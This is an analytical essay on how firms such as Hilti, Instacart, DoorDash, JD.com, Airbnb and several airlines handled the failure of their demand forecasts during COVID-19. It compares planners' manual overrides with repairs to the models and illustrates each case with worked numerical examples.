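te Lindert's *Pandemic accelerates implementation of IBP* reports an account by Federico Scotti di Uccio, a planning manager at Hilti, which makes tools for the construction industry. Hilti had spent the two years before the pandemic setting up sales and operations planning, a monthly cycle in which sales, factories and central planners agree on one forecast and one production plan. In 2019 its forecasts, measured four months ahead, became five percentage points more accurate, and their average bias was zero. When the pandemic broke out, daily sales fell by 80–90% within a week, and the forecasts became much more biased and much less reliable.

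Hilti switched from monthly to weekly planning, drew up new scenarios, adjusted its forecasts and cut production. From the summer, it went back to monthly planning in almost all markets. By the end of 2020, bias and reliability were almost back to their earlier levels.

Hilti kept its forecasting system rather than replacing it with human judgment. In *Case Study* (Dworak, 2021), the company's head of global forecasting credits the recovery to a central statistical forecasting team working with a collaborative process. The forecasts were statistical, and according to te Lindert, Hilti planned to use more machine learning later. Dworak and Young add that Hilti corrected its sales history so that the lockdown weeks would not distort later forecasts. Without that correction, a seasonal method could have treated the collapse of spring 2020 as a normal seasonal pattern and forecast another in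 2021.

The weekly cycle probably helped because it made planners return to their entries. In a monthly cycle, a planner may leave a mistaken change to a forecast in place for four weeks. Still, Hilti's managers were describing their own work, and demand was also becoming steadier as building sites reopened. Forecasts might have improved by the end of the year without the extra meetings.

### The missing comparison

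No published study appears to compare planners' demand forecasts with the model's unadjusted forecasts at the same firm in the spring of 2020. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022), in *Post-script*, looked for research on how COVID-19 affected forecasting at individual retailers and had found none by September 2021. They suspected that retailers' forecasters had been too busy to work with academics. They had no doubt that judgment replaced models for many products early in the pandemic, but they gave no figures on how accurate the judgmental forecasts were.

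They also warned against giving up all model-based forecasting too soon, because part of what a model has learned may still hold. Suppose a product normally sells 100 units in April and 150 in July, and the pandemic cuts its sales by 40%. A planner who scales the model's forecasts down to 60 and 90 keeps the summer rise, which would be lost if the planner dropped the model and entered 60 for every month.

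*Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) tested models on the most popular items of a distributor in Bosnia and Herzegovina and found that accuracy hardly changed in the first twelve months of COVID-19. However, a yearly average can include months with much larger errors, and popular items tend to be the easiest to forecast. The test also had no human forecasts, so it can't show whether planners' changes would have improved accuracy.

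The closest thing to a full comparison concerns safety stock, the extra units a shop holds in case the forecast is wrong. In *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues studied one distribution center of a European online grocer, using daily records for 17 products from the year to September 2019 and for 28 products in 2020. The grocer's buyers could not easily change the demand forecasts, but they could change order sizes by adjusting the safety stock. The researchers simulated what would have happened if the buyers had followed a formula instead.

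They tested three plain statistical formulas for setting safety stock. The first, which they believe the grocer was already using, bases it on how much the forecast errors varied over the past 30 days. The second, exponential smoothing, gives far more weight to the latest error. Suppose errors have typically been about 10 units and today's is 50. The estimate of the typical error rises to only about 13 under the 30-day formula, but to √(0.5 × 10² + 0.5 × 50²), or about 36, under exponential smoothing with half the weight on today's error. The third, GARCH, is a more elaborate method that economists use for volatile markets.

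Before the pandemic, no formula clearly achieved higher availability (the share of days a product was in stock) than the buyers did, but in 2020 all three would have. Following the existing formula would have raised availability by 10.6%, from roughly 84% of days to 93%, and following either of the faster formulas would have raised it by 16.2%. None of the three would have needed more stock on average. The buyers tended to order more than the existing formula recommended and still ran out more often, so they probably held the extra stock in the wrong products or at the wrong times.

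This is evidence that people's changes did harm, but it comes from only 28 products at one site. Wang and colleagues had to infer which formula the grocer used. They also treated sales as demand, as they acknowledge, so on days when a product sold out, the simulated formula had less demand to meet than the buyers did. They assumed that suppliers would have delivered the same fraction of any order. The buyers mostly left the demand forecasts alone, so the study provides little evidence about planners who overrode a forecast.

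A proper study of overrides would need the system's forecast before each change, the time of the change, the planner's reason, and unfilled orders as well as sales. It would also have to include products that planners left alone. Planners tend to step in where the model looks worst, so a gain on those products doesn't mean they would have improved the forecasts for the rest. The best study would let planners change the forecasts for only a random half of the products. Few firms would have agreed to that in March 2020, and many may not have kept even the basic records. Sroginis notes that planners typically make adjustments outside the forecasting software, which makes the changes hard to track.

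### Lockdown news or overreaction

Without that study, people in the field have interpreted the spring of 2020 in two ways. One is that planners had information that the models lacked. Supply Chain 247's *7 Actions to Drive Demand Planning During the COVID-19 Pandemic* lists closures, border controls and hoarding among the things planners had to anticipate, and says that traditional statistical models could not pick up the new patterns quickly.

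Planners' changes surely made forecasts more accurate when a closure had been announced. A planner who reads that a shop must close on Monday can set its forecast to zero at once, while a moving average of past sales would stay above zero and keep generating orders for weeks.

The opposing view is that people overreacted and that better data would have served firms better. Harvard Business Review argues that when forecasts break down, managers revert to gut instinct and add bias to already noisy data. For example, some companies with much of their business in the southern United States at first thought that early trends in New York were irrelevant to them. The article's main success story is a global food firm that, some months into the pandemic, built a forecasting tool from phone location data and about two dozen other predictors. The tool was more accurate than the sales representatives'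 earlier estimates, but the article does not say by how much. Consultants also have an interest in firms buying such work.

The two accounts apply to different weeks. Knowing about a lockdown before it shows up in sales is a large but brief advantage. At the manufacturers in E2open's data, forecast error stopped falling and leveled out after about four weeks, which suggests that sales figures by then reflected much of the early news. Planners still had to judge how large the change was and how long it would last. They had no special knowledge of either, and the override studies give reason to expect that they were too optimistic and made too many changes.

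Planners can also put what people know into the model instead of overriding its forecasts. Harvard Business Review describes a baked-goods company whose algorithm expected higher demand on certain national holidays. Its field staff knew that state fairs, fishing tournaments and minor-league baseball mattered more in some markets, and adding those events made the forecasts much more accurate. In the spare parts experiment, merchants likewise changed the input and left the calculation to the algorithm.

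Software can now attempt the planner's part of this work. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) uses an agent built on a large language model to revise a statistical forecast. The agent may make only certain kinds of changes and must have evidence for each. Such an agent could read an announcement that shops would close on Monday, which forecasting systems could not do in 2020. Like a planner, it would also have to determine when to remove the change.

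## Platforms that repaired their models instead of replacing them

Instacart, DoorDash, JD.com and Airbnb kept using prediction models through the pandemic. Their engineers changed the models, and other staff stepped in at particular points. Most public information about these repairs comes from the companies' own employees, who have more reason to publish a repair that worked than one that failed. Even so, their accounts are more detailed than the retailers' interviews, and DoorDash also reported which changes made no difference.

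### Instacart's ten-day window

Instacart takes grocery orders online and sends shoppers to collect the goods from ordinary stores. It doesn't own the stock and can't see the shelves, so a machine learning model estimates the probability that a shopper will find each item at each store. When the probability is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a possible replacement.

In mid-March 2020, customers emptied many store shelves. In *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, Vanian (2020) reports that a measure of how many items Instacart's shoppers found fell from 93% to 61%. Engineers had been training the company's item-availability model on several weeks of records in which shoppers marked items as found or not found, and they cut this to ten days at most. They also began scoring hundreds of millions of items every hour instead of every three hours,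 and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. By early June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

Sharath Rao, Instacart's machine learning director, described the shorter window as a trade-off between the volume of data and its "freshness". For example, if shoppers find toilet paper at a store 95% of the time until panic buying starts and 40% of the time afterwards, a short moving average of their reports will fall towards 40% faster than a long one, but it will be based on fewer reports.

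| Days since the change | True rate | 28-day average | 10-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 40% | 85% | 68% |
| 10 | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| 28 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

After ten days, the longer average is still 35 percentage points too high. But the shorter one uses fewer reports, so chance affects it more. The typical chance error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of reports. If shoppers look for toilet paper four times a day, ten days produce 40 reports and a typical error of about 8 points, while 28 days produce 112 reports and an error of about 5 points. The shorter average is therefore much more accurate soon after the change, but slightly less accurate once the new rate has settled.

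The short window works poorly for an item that shoppers look for only once every five days, because ten days produce only two reports. The typical chance error is then about 35 points, as bad as the error from stale data. A machine learning model can reduce this error by learning from similar items and stores, which a separate average for each item cannot do.

A short window also gives passing events more weight. Just before Vanian's article appeared, the protests over George Floyd's death had affected which grocery stores were open and how well stocked they were. A week of such disruption makes up most of a ten-day window but only a quarter of a 28-day one. This may help Instacart, since its customers mainly need to know what is in stock when they order.

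The engineers probably deserve only part of the credit for the recovery to 85%. Vanian describes the measure in one place as how many items shoppers found and in another as how often the model was correct. Restocked shelves would have raised it either way, since shoppers would have found more items and a model that expects most items to be in stock would have been right more often.

Instacart later acknowledged that its models respond slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations. To react faster, the company built thresholds that determine which items customers can order, based on the model's estimated probability that an item is in stock. Staff can set different thresholds for each retailer, location or product category and change them without training a new model. If they raise a threshold from 50% to 70%, customers receive more of what they order, but the app also hides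 some items that are on the shelf.

Adjusting the threshold lets a person quickly change how the app treats millions of items, but it works only if the model still ranks the items in roughly the right order. If the model relies on old data and gives toilet paper a 90% probability of being in stock at every store, no threshold can separate the stores that have it from those that don't. A high threshold can also delay the model's recovery. When customers can't order an item, shoppers have no reason to look for it, so the model gets no reports that the item is back in stock.

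### DoorDash's full year of data

DoorDash delivers restaurant meals and has to predict how many drivers it will need in each area. Its demand model makes thousands of predictions a day, one for each region and half hour. The company uses these predictions to tell drivers about busy periods in advance and offer extra pay. If a prediction is too low, meals arrive late, and if it is too high, drivers wait without orders.

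DoorDash's demand model began to underpredict badly when restaurants closed their dining rooms, according to *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020). Its performance partly recovered before anyone rebuilt it, probably because its inputs included demand on recent days. Cai, a summer intern at DoorDash, worked on an improved version and published the results in September.

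The model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to predict a chosen percentile of demand, not the average. To judge it, DoorDash calculates the share of each day's orders that came from regions and half hours where the prediction was too high. For example, if a region had 100, 60 and 40 orders in three half hours, and the prediction was too high for the first and last, the share would be 140 out of 200, or 70%. DoorDash wants the share to stay within a target range because a very high share means idle drivers almost everywhere and a very low one means late meals.

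Cai expected old data to hurt the model, so he tried training on only a sample of the pre-pandemic records. In a separate test, he used fewer of the records from the volatile first weeks of the pandemic. Neither change helped, and some versions did worse. Removing holidays made almost no difference. But extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year improved the model significantly.

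Models that Cai trained on pandemic data tended to overestimate demand, apparently because demand had grown so fast that they had learned to predict higher demand than in the recent past. He tried to correct this by removing some of the inputs that recorded past demand, but the predictions got worse. They improved when he gave the model the day of the week and the time to the nearest meal directly, rather than having it infer them from dates and clock times.

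In a three-week test, the new model stayed within the target range 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old one. The comparison doesn't measure the recovery from the worst days of March, since the old model had already adapted somewhat by the time of the test. The longer training period was also only one of several changes. Another was moving the model's target from the top of the range to the middle, which should by itself keep more predictions inside the range. DoorDash then sent half of its prediction traffic to the new model to check the effect on the business before switching completely.

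DoorDash's and Instacart's models were predicting different things, so DoorDash's result does not show that Instacart was wrong to use a shorter window. DoorDash's model took the current level of demand from its inputs. Suppose orders on a Friday are usually 1.5 times the recent daily average. If the average doubles from 100 to 200, the forecast rises from 150 to 300, even though the ratio of 1.5 comes from old data. A full year of Fridays gives a better estimate of that ratio than eight weeks do. The method would still have failed in the first days of lockdown, before the recent average caught up.

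Stock on a shelf has no equally reliable weekly pattern, and a store that had plenty of toilet paper last month may have none today. Instacart could also discard data with less harm, because it gets a new record whenever a shopper looks for an item, while DoorDash gets only 48 half-hour totals per region each day. Instacart shortened its window while shopping habits were still changing, whereas Cai worked after demand had become more predictable. Cai also tested the alternatives, but Vanian reports no such test at Instacart, so it is uncertain how much of Instacart's recovery came from the shorter window.

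Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, warn retailers against training only on recent data, because many models need a lot of examples and much of people's behavior didn't change in the pandemic. People who buy hot dogs still tend to buy buns. The researchers suggest dividing past data into periods before, during and after panic buying, mixing samples of different sizes from the older periods with the newest data, and keeping the mix that performs best. Cai ran similar experiments, and his best mix included the old data. However, a firm can't compare mixes until it has some weeks of new outcomes to test them on.

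A firm can also make a model more responsive by changing its inputs, without discarding old examples. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba did roughly this, according to *How the pandemic readied Alibaba's AI for the world's biggest shopping day* (2020). Its logistics division relied less on seasonal patterns and more on the previous week's sales and the number of COVID-19 cases in each province.

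### People's estimates as part of DoorDash's forecast

In *Why Good Forecasts Treat Human Input as Part of the Model* (Seo, 2021), a DoorDash data scientist argues that a company should build people's knowledge into its forecasting system. People can correct past data before the model is trained on it, or adjust the model's forecast afterwards.

Seo tested whether correcting past data improved exponential smoothing forecasts of one market's daily deliveries, which included a sharp holiday dip. When a person replaced the abnormal week with the week before it, forecast error fell by 19%. An automatic smoothing filter cut it by 15%, and the two together by 35%. This is a single example, and it measures how well someone corrected past data, which is easier than predicting the future. It does suggest that people can help by marking the weeks a model should not learn from, as Hilti's forecasters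 did with their lockdown sales.

Adjusting the forecast makes more sense when staff know about something that isn't in the model's data. In September 2019, DoorDash gave away a million Big Macs, a far larger promotion than any in its records. The marketing team had already estimated how many extra orders such a promotion would bring. In Seo's example, someone might add 100,000 deliveries to Saturday's forecast, and software would then divide them among the regions in proportion to their usual orders, so a region that normally gets 2% of orders would have its forecast raised by 2,000.

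This arrangement lets a few people influence thousands of predictions without reviewing each one. But dividing the extra orders in the usual proportions could cause large errors in a pandemic, when one city closes its restaurants weeks before another. Seo gives no figures on how accurate the marketing team's estimates were. People who plan a promotion may well be too optimistic about it, like the sales staff who raised forecasts at other companies.

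### JD.com's software and its sales managers

When the outbreak reached JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, during the Chinese New Year holiday of early 2020, its recommendation software began suggesting medicine to people who bought masks, as if they were already sick. Hand sanitizer would have been more useful. JD later gave the software information on case numbers, news and public mood on social media. The company reported a 3% increase in the rate at which customers clicked on its recommendations.

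Past sales were no guide to how many masks people would need. *In-depth Report* (Kidron and Wang, 2020), a post on JD's corporate blog, describes how the company's scientists used an SEIR model instead. This is a standard set of epidemiological equations, not machine learning. It divides a population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered, and calculates how many move from one group to the next. JD used it to estimate the number of patients in each region, then the demand for masks and disinfectant. It used these estimates to send scarce stock where people needed it most.

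Other software at JD moved stock between warehouses as roads closed and filled some orders from nearby stores. A warning model flagged more than 200 suspected cases of merchants raising prices abnormally or selling goods they didn't have, which the company then dealt with. Forecasts couldn't increase production, so procurement staff got manufacturers to produce more. Scientists had also made the most important forecasting decision themselves when they chose to base forecasts on an epidemic model instead of past sales.

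Shen and Sun (2023), in *Strengthening supply chain resilience during COVID‐19*, used JD's operating data to study how the pandemic affected its supply chain and how the company responded. The study is not independent of JD. Kidron and Wang identify Max Shen as JD's chief scientist for supply chain management and quote him explaining the company's response. He also co-wrote *Digital twin-driven smart supply chain* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) with JD employees. In *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for JD, list the Shen and Sun study among their own department's work. These ties don't make the data wrong, but Shen was partly assessing work he shared responsibility for.

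Adulyasak and colleagues cite research showing that AI-based planning raised JD's in-stock rate for essential products by 50% in February 2020. A rate that rises by half can't have started above 67%, so the comparison must begin during a severe shortage. The rate would probably have risen somewhat without better software, as manufacturers increased production.

People also still had the final say over much of JD's ordinary restocking. According to Hu and colleagues, software recommended an order, and a sales manager could accept, change or ignore it. From February to May 2020, JD tried out a new neural network on a small set of products, then extended it to tea utensils and condiments. In May, managers accepted 14% of its recommended orders unchanged, measured by value. Within two months, that share had risen to about 71%.

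Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the managers had come to trust the software's accuracy. But the algorithm team was in close contact with the managers throughout the trial, which may have encouraged them to accept the software's recommendations. Better evidence is that products under the new system held less stock relative to their sales than similar products that managers still restocked by hand. Holding less stock is a gain only if products don't run out more often, which the trial's two key measures did not track.

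JD also wrote rules for when to override its normal commercial software in an emergency. Each day, the system calculates how long each district's backlog of orders would take to clear at JD's current delivery rate and at its normal capacity. If 80,000 orders are waiting and JD is delivering 10,000 a day instead of its usual 20,000, the backlog would take eight days to clear at the current rate and four at the normal one. JD declares a yellow alert and gives customers new delivery dates if the time at the current rate stays above seven days for two days running and the time at normal capacity is above three days. At the most serious level, red, it also switches its promotions, advertising and recommendations to emergency settings.

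JD's designers added the two-day condition because a single bad day, such as one when all workers had to take COVID-19 tests, could trigger a short-lived alert. They preferred these calculations to reports from local staff, which they considered subjective. Hu and colleagues' examples come from the 2022 lockdowns, so JD may not have had the full system in early 2020.

### Airbnb and the assumptions left behind

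Airbnb forecasts bookings, cancellations and other quantities for thousands of travel markets. Katz explains in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that many of the company's financial forecasts depend on how far ahead guests book, because a booking made today may be for a trip in three days or three months. Katz, Savage and Coles (2025) found in *Lead Times in Flux* that the time between booking and trip changed abruptly in the pandemic and later recovered only partly. Airbnb's forecasters therefore couldn't assume that the pandemic's changes were all temporary or all permanent.

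Katz, who leads a data science team at Airbnb, argues in *How we knew COVID was over* that people use "retrain" for decisions they should keep separate. Refitting keeps the model's structure and updates its parameters with newer data. Respecifying changes the structure, for example by adding an input or removing an assumption. Forecasters can also hold, leaving the model unchanged after a forecast misses. Most teams refit on a schedule, so they rarely consider the alternatives.

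Airbnb's forecasts for individual destinations show why refitting can fail. Before 2020, the estimate for a destination with little data was a weighted average of its own data and data from comparable destinations with long histories. During the recovery, some destinations came back quickly while others stayed flat for quarters. Suppose one destination has returned to 90% of its old bookings and its group to 50%. With equal weights, the estimate is 70%, which is far too low. For a destination in the same group that has recovered to only 20%, the estimate is 35%, which is too high.

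The forecasters first refit the model on new data, but it still averaged markets that no longer resembled each other. According to Katz, the estimates swung from quarter to quarter, and the error was about three times its pre-pandemic level. The team then changed the model's structure so that the estimate for each market drew on data from neighboring places and from places with a similar recovery. On held-out data, this cut the error by slightly more than half compared with refitting, though the error was still up to one and a half times its pre-pandemic level.

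The failure was also hard to see from the model's output. Katz writes in *When history fails you, borrow from geography* that a model whose basic assumption has broken "fails confidently". It gives a narrow range around the wrong answer, so a manager who overrode forecasts only when the model reported high uncertainty would have missed these failures.

Another Airbnb model learned a change in when guests cancelled at the height of the pandemic disruption. The assumption that they would keep cancelling at those times stayed in the model long after guests had gone back to normal. Each scheduled refit looked fine, but the forecast kept missing in the same direction until someone investigated and removed the assumption.

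Suppose guests make 10,000 bookings for one month and eventually cancel 2,000. Normally, 80% of cancellations come more than a week before the trip. With a week to go, a forecaster sees 1,600 cancellations and correctly expects another 400, leaving 8,000 stays. If the model still assumes that half of all cancellations come in the last week, it predicts another 1,600 and forecasts only 6,800 stays, an error that better data on the number of bookings would not correct.

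This is the same mistake as leaving in the planner's entry of 300, but it is harder to find because the assumption is inside the model, not in a field that someone can check. Everyone who uses the forecast may miss it, and Katz notes that no one schedules its removal.

Katz's main test for such an assumption is whether the forecasts keep missing in the same direction. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, six misses in a row in the same direction would happen only about 3% of the time. The test is useful after a crisis but slow during one, since six monthly forecasts take half a year. Katz recommends changing the model's structure if the errors are in the same direction and growing, leaving the model alone if they are within its normal range, and refitting it otherwise.

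Airbnb has also made the opposite mistake of reacting too quickly. When a large event led many people to book earlier than usual in one market, the team refitted the model early, and its next two forecasts were too high. Another time, a currency movement threw off a forecast, and the team first wanted to build a new model. Instead, they allowed the existing one a wider range of possible values, and it worked adequately until the disturbance passed.

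These examples all come from Airbnb, and outsiders can't check them. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) sets out a formal way to decide when an update is worth its cost. The paper's public evidence comes from simulated data, and its Airbnb illustration uses company data that Katz cannot release. Katz says the team relies on the plain questions in daily work rather than the mathematics.

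### Whether these firms could have gone manual

Instacart could not have replaced its model with human estimates, because no staff could assess hundreds of millions of items, let alone every hour. In a sense the company already had a manual fallback, since shoppers eventually checked the shelves. But they did so only after the customer had ordered, and cancellations because of missing items rose sharply early in the pandemic. A more practical fallback would have been a crude rule, such as marking toilet paper as doubtful at every store until enough shoppers had reported finding it.

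DoorDash made thousands of predictions a day, which was closer to what people could handle, though not one by one for long. Staff could have taken last week's orders for the same half hour and multiplied them by an estimate of each city's growth. That would have worked poorly in the first week of lockdown and probably fairly well after a few weeks, but by then the old model was recovering anyway. DoorDash was in any case removing manual steps. Newcomb (2021) reports in *How Zipcar and DoorDash leaned on A.I. during the pandemic* that drivers who found a restaurant closed could photograph the hours on its door, and software would read them and update the app without anyone at the company stepping in.

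Airbnb had more time because other teams used its forecasts for planning. Analysts at some airlines took over the forecasting, and Airbnb's analysts could plausibly have done something similar by estimating totals for countries or regions by hand, then using a formula to divide them among thousands of markets. They would still have faced the problem that broke the model, because the old proportions between markets no longer held.

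JD was the best prepared of the four to restock by hand, at least for the products its sales managers already handled. The managers were still changing or ignoring most of the new software's recommendations in May 2020, so they had recent practice and a working system for entering their own orders. At Instacart and DoorDash, the people who could respond to a failing model were mainly engineers, who needed recent data and a safe way to deploy a new version.

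## Airlines that turned off demand forecasts

Unlike Instacart and DoorDash, airlines had a staff of analysts whose ordinary job was to check a demand model and adjust its inputs. They work in revenue management, deciding how many seats on each flight to sell at each fare. When bookings collapsed in 2020, many airlines stopped trusting their forecasts and had people estimate demand by hand. No airline appears to have published figures on how accurate those estimates were.

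### How an airline decides how many cheap seats to sell

An airline can't sell a seat after the flight has left. Leisure travelers usually book early and look for low fares, while business travelers book late and pay more. If the airline sells too many cheap seats early, it has to turn away people who would have paid more, but if it sells too few, the plane leaves with empty seats.

Airline staff first set a list of fares for each route. Forecasting software then uses past bookings to estimate how many people will want each fare on each future flight. A program called an optimizer uses the forecast to look for the most profitable split of seats between fares, and limits the number on sale at each fare. New bookings are added to the history used for later forecasts. Analysts can step in at almost every point, by raising or lowering a forecast, changing the optimizer's results, closing a fare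 themselves, or excluding an abnormal week from the history.

Suppose a plane has 150 seats and two fares, $100 and $400, and the $100 customers book first. Holding one more seat for a $400 customer is worthwhile if the chance of selling it is above 25%, since $400 times that chance is then more than $100. If the airline expects 60 customers at $400, with a typical error of 20 either way, the chance falls to 25% at about the 73rd seat, so it should hold 73 seats and sell at most 77 at $100. The trade-off is the same as in the textbook rule for stock, with an empty seat in place of a leftover unit.

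The optimizer usually uses older mathematics rather than machine learning. According to *Operational Research* (2023), a review of the field, airlines widely use Expected Marginal Seat Revenue, a method Peter Belobaba published in 1987 that extends this kind of calculation to many fares. Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues found in *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2024) that a large US airline used it, with separate departments supplying the inputs.

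Airlines have traditionally forecast demand with time series methods, which use statistics to project past bookings forward. Some had added machine learning by 2020. *Airline response to COVID-19* (Garrow, Marla and Clarke, INFORMS, 2021) reports that Sander Stomph, a vice president at KLM, said the training data for machine learning algorithms were no longer valid. Other airlines reveal less about their methods. A diagram in *UP from the Abyss* (2022), a set of United Airlines slides on its revenue management, labels the core of the system "Secret Sauce". Much of what airlines turned off in 2020 was probably statistical forecasting, which, like machine learning, failed because past data were no longer valid.

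### Empty planes and a spoiled history

Global demand for flights fell by 90–95% in the spring of 2020, according to *Airline OR Innovations Soar During COVID-19 Recovery* (Garrow, Lurkin and Marla, 2022), a summary of four industry conferences. INFORMS reports that the remaining passengers were booking only about ten days ahead and that nearly all tickets had become refundable.

Late booking alone can make a forecast much too low. Suppose a flight normally has 60 of its eventual 100 bookings two weeks before departure. If it has only 10 at that point, a system that divides by the usual 60% will forecast about 17 in total. But if most customers now book in the last ten days, the flight may still end up with 50.

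Cancelled flights left misleading records. In *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times*, Jander describes the problem from the perspective of PROS, which sells revenue management software. As with closed shops, the system may treat a cancelled flight's zero bookings as zero demand. It may also count passengers whom the airline moves to another date as new demand for that date.

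Booking history was also a poor record of what customers wanted, even in normal years. *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) explains that past bookings depend on the prices and seats the airline offered, and that forecasts based on those bookings then limit future ones. Airlines try to correct for this by estimating how many people would have booked if the fare had stayed open, which is harder when both demand and the flight schedule keep changing.

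In the 150-seat example, a forecast from before the pandemic makes the airline hold too many seats during the slump, while one learned during the slump makes it hold too few when demand returns. If the slump leaves 5 customers at $400 and the system learns to forecast 5, with a typical error of 5, it will hold only 8 seats when demand comes back.

| | Slump, with the old forecast | Recovery, with a forecast learned in the slump |
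|---|---|---|
| Forecast of $400 customers | 60 | 5 |
| Actual $400 customers | 5 | 60 |
| Seats held for them | 73 | 8 |
| People who want the $100 fare | 90 | 150 |
| Revenue | $9,700 | $17,400 |
| Revenue with the right forecast | $11,000 | $31,700 |

The old forecast costs the airline $1,300 in the slump, because it turns away 13 cheap-fare customers while 68 seats stay empty. The spoiled forecast costs $14,300 in the recovery, because 52 people who would have paid $400 find the plane full. The error may also persist, since the system will record only 8 sales at $400. These numbers are invented, but a bad split of the seats matters less when planes are nearly empty, because there is room for almost everyone. Airlines therefore stood to lose more by including slump bookings in their historical data than by using a bad forecast, or none, for a few months.

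According to INFORMS, Belobaba, now at MIT, said at an industry panel in October 2020 that revenue management had always been about protecting seats when demand was very high, and that this was no longer the situation. He thought it had become more important to estimate how customers respond to price, because people buy the cheaper ticket if it is on sale.

This makes it risky for an analyst to open every cheap seat on an empty plane. In the slump example, doing so brings in $1,300 from 13 more customers at $100 each. But if the five late customers also buy the $100 ticket, the airline loses 5 × $300 = $1,500 from them, leaving it $200 worse off than if it had kept the old forecast.

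Oliver Ranson, a pricing consultant and former Qatar Airways executive, told the columnist Fickling that airlines were "flying blind if they rely on the old data". Airlines normally raise fares close to departure because only people with urgent trips book so late. In the pandemic, even this link between late booking and high fares had become doubtful, because the most committed travelers might be those willing to book months ahead and risk a cancellation.

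### Forecasts by hand and a frozen history

Many airlines first went back to forecasting demand manually or began to use data on customers' flight searches, according to Garrow, Marla and Clarke (INFORMS). Their account, which draws on what airline staff said at conferences and on an earlier article, is good evidence that the practice was common. It doesn't give the number of airlines, describe the manual process or show how many flights a typical analyst changed.

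United was more specific about when it made the change. In its slides, under the early phases of the pandemic, it listed excess capacity and wrote "turn off" for the forecasts. This was a pause, in the terms used for other firms. The timing fits the arithmetic above, since a forecast is least useful when seats far outnumber passengers. The slides do not describe what United used instead, though its system diagram includes a channel for "User Adjustments".

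When airlines switched to manual forecasting, analysts must have changed forecasts for whole groups of flights and left most of the remaining work to the optimizer, because people could not have decided every seat limit. An airline with 1,000 departures a day that sells tickets 330 days ahead has 330,000 future flights on sale. Reviewing each one once, at one minute per flight, would take 5,500 hours, or a week's work for about 138 people.

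Airlines normally forecast demand from city to city. Because there were so few bookings, Amadeus, which supplies many airlines with revenue management software, advised them in its plan for the recovery to look at demand from country to country instead, and to keep as many seats on sale as possible so that they could learn from what customers searched for and bought.

Amadeus's forecasting system normally learns from a year of records on departed flights, then adjusts the forecast using live sales for upcoming flights. Amadeus also stopped updating the records of departed flights, so the forecast stayed as it was before the pandemic, and analysts controlled their flights by making changes on top of it.

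A frozen forecast was far too high, but it gave analysts a fixed starting point. If the frozen forecast is 100 bookings and an analyst thinks demand is at 30% of normal, a 70% cut gives 30. If the system kept learning and its forecast fell to 60, the same cut would give 18, and the analyst would have to keep revising the cut. The freeze also kept the months of cancellations out of the booking history that the airline would need later.

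Alaska Airlines was switching to a new Amadeus system at the time, so it was able to limit how much historical data it loaded, according to Kevin Ger, who ran its revenue management and spoke to Skift in September 2020.

Low-cost carriers had less forecasting to turn off. John Harrison, a former head of revenue management at Iberia, told Fickling that their systems already depended more on live bookings than on historical forecasts. Their flights are also simpler to manage because most passengers don't take connecting flights.

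Airlines still used software for other kinds of planning. According to Garrow and colleagues, most had planned crew numbers in spreadsheets before the pandemic, but many moved to optimization software because they had to compare several scenarios before deciding on layoffs. In late March 2020, Southwest used a program that builds flight schedules from scratch to create its May schedule. The share of its flights on time rose from about 40% in April to 90% or more in May, though emptier airports presumably helped. An optimizer remains useful in a shock if someone can give it reasonable inputs, but the forecasts used as inputs in revenue management had failed.

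### Air Canada's test for going back

Air Canada had a procedure to keep manual forecasts from staying in place after they stopped being useful. Richard Cleaz-Savoyen, its director of revenue optimization, said the airline checked whether forecasts based on historical data had become consistent and stable before switching back to them. It began with forecasts of no-shows, passengers who hold a ticket but do not turn up. According to INFORMS, Air Canada planned a similar test for demand forecasts and would decide market by market whether to switch back.

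Airlines use no-show forecasts to decide how many extra tickets to sell. If 10% of passengers usually don't show up, an airline can sell 166 tickets for a 150-seat plane and expect about 149 people. If no-shows jump to 30%, only about 116 people turn up and about 34 seats stay empty. An analyst might then raise sales to 214 tickets. But if no-shows return to 10% and nobody reverses the change, about 193 people will arrive for 150 seats.

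No-shows were probably a sensible place to start. The airline learns the true rate as soon as each flight leaves, and which fares were on sale affects that rate less than it affects demand. Going market by market also makes sense for demand, because borders reopened at different times. A domestic route could be almost normal while an intercontinental route had hardly any passengers.

The published description gives no thresholds, so it is hard to judge how strict the test was. Stability alone would be a weak requirement, since a forecast that never changes is stable but can be wrong. A useful test also has to compare forecasts with outcomes, as Airbnb's forecasters did when they looked for repeated misses in the same direction.

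### Keeping the parts of the forecast that still held

Amadeus developed a method called Active Forecast Adjustment so that airlines could return to demand forecasts without waiting for a full year of clean data. Amadeus expected seasonal and day-of-week patterns to survive the pandemic, but total demand, the timing of bookings and customers' willingness to pay to be volatile. The software keeps the seasonal and day-of-week patterns from the old data and adjusts the rest to reduce errors in forecasting recent sales.

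Suppose the frozen history gives a forecast of 120 bookings for a Friday flight and 80 for a Tuesday flight. If recent sales across the whole market are at 40% of the system's forecast, the system lowers the two numbers to 48 and 32. The Friday forecast is still 50% higher than the Tuesday one, and no analyst has to enter either number. DoorDash's model also combined recent demand with an older weekly pattern.

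The method depends on dividing the parts correctly. If business travelers fly less and leisure travelers fly more, the busiest days of the week may also change, and a single percentage adjustment for the market will not correct for that. Garrow and colleagues report, however, that monthly and day-of-week patterns remained stable during the pandemic.

Torre (2025), who works for Amadeus, reports in *The role of revenue management in modern airline retailing* that the airline SAS tried the method on 92 routes during its recovery and improved its forecast accuracy by 30% compared with its pre-pandemic baseline. It is unclear whether that baseline is SAS's accuracy before the pandemic or the old method's accuracy during the recovery. In either case, the result is for a repaired model and doesn't show how accurately SAS's analysts had forecast by hand.

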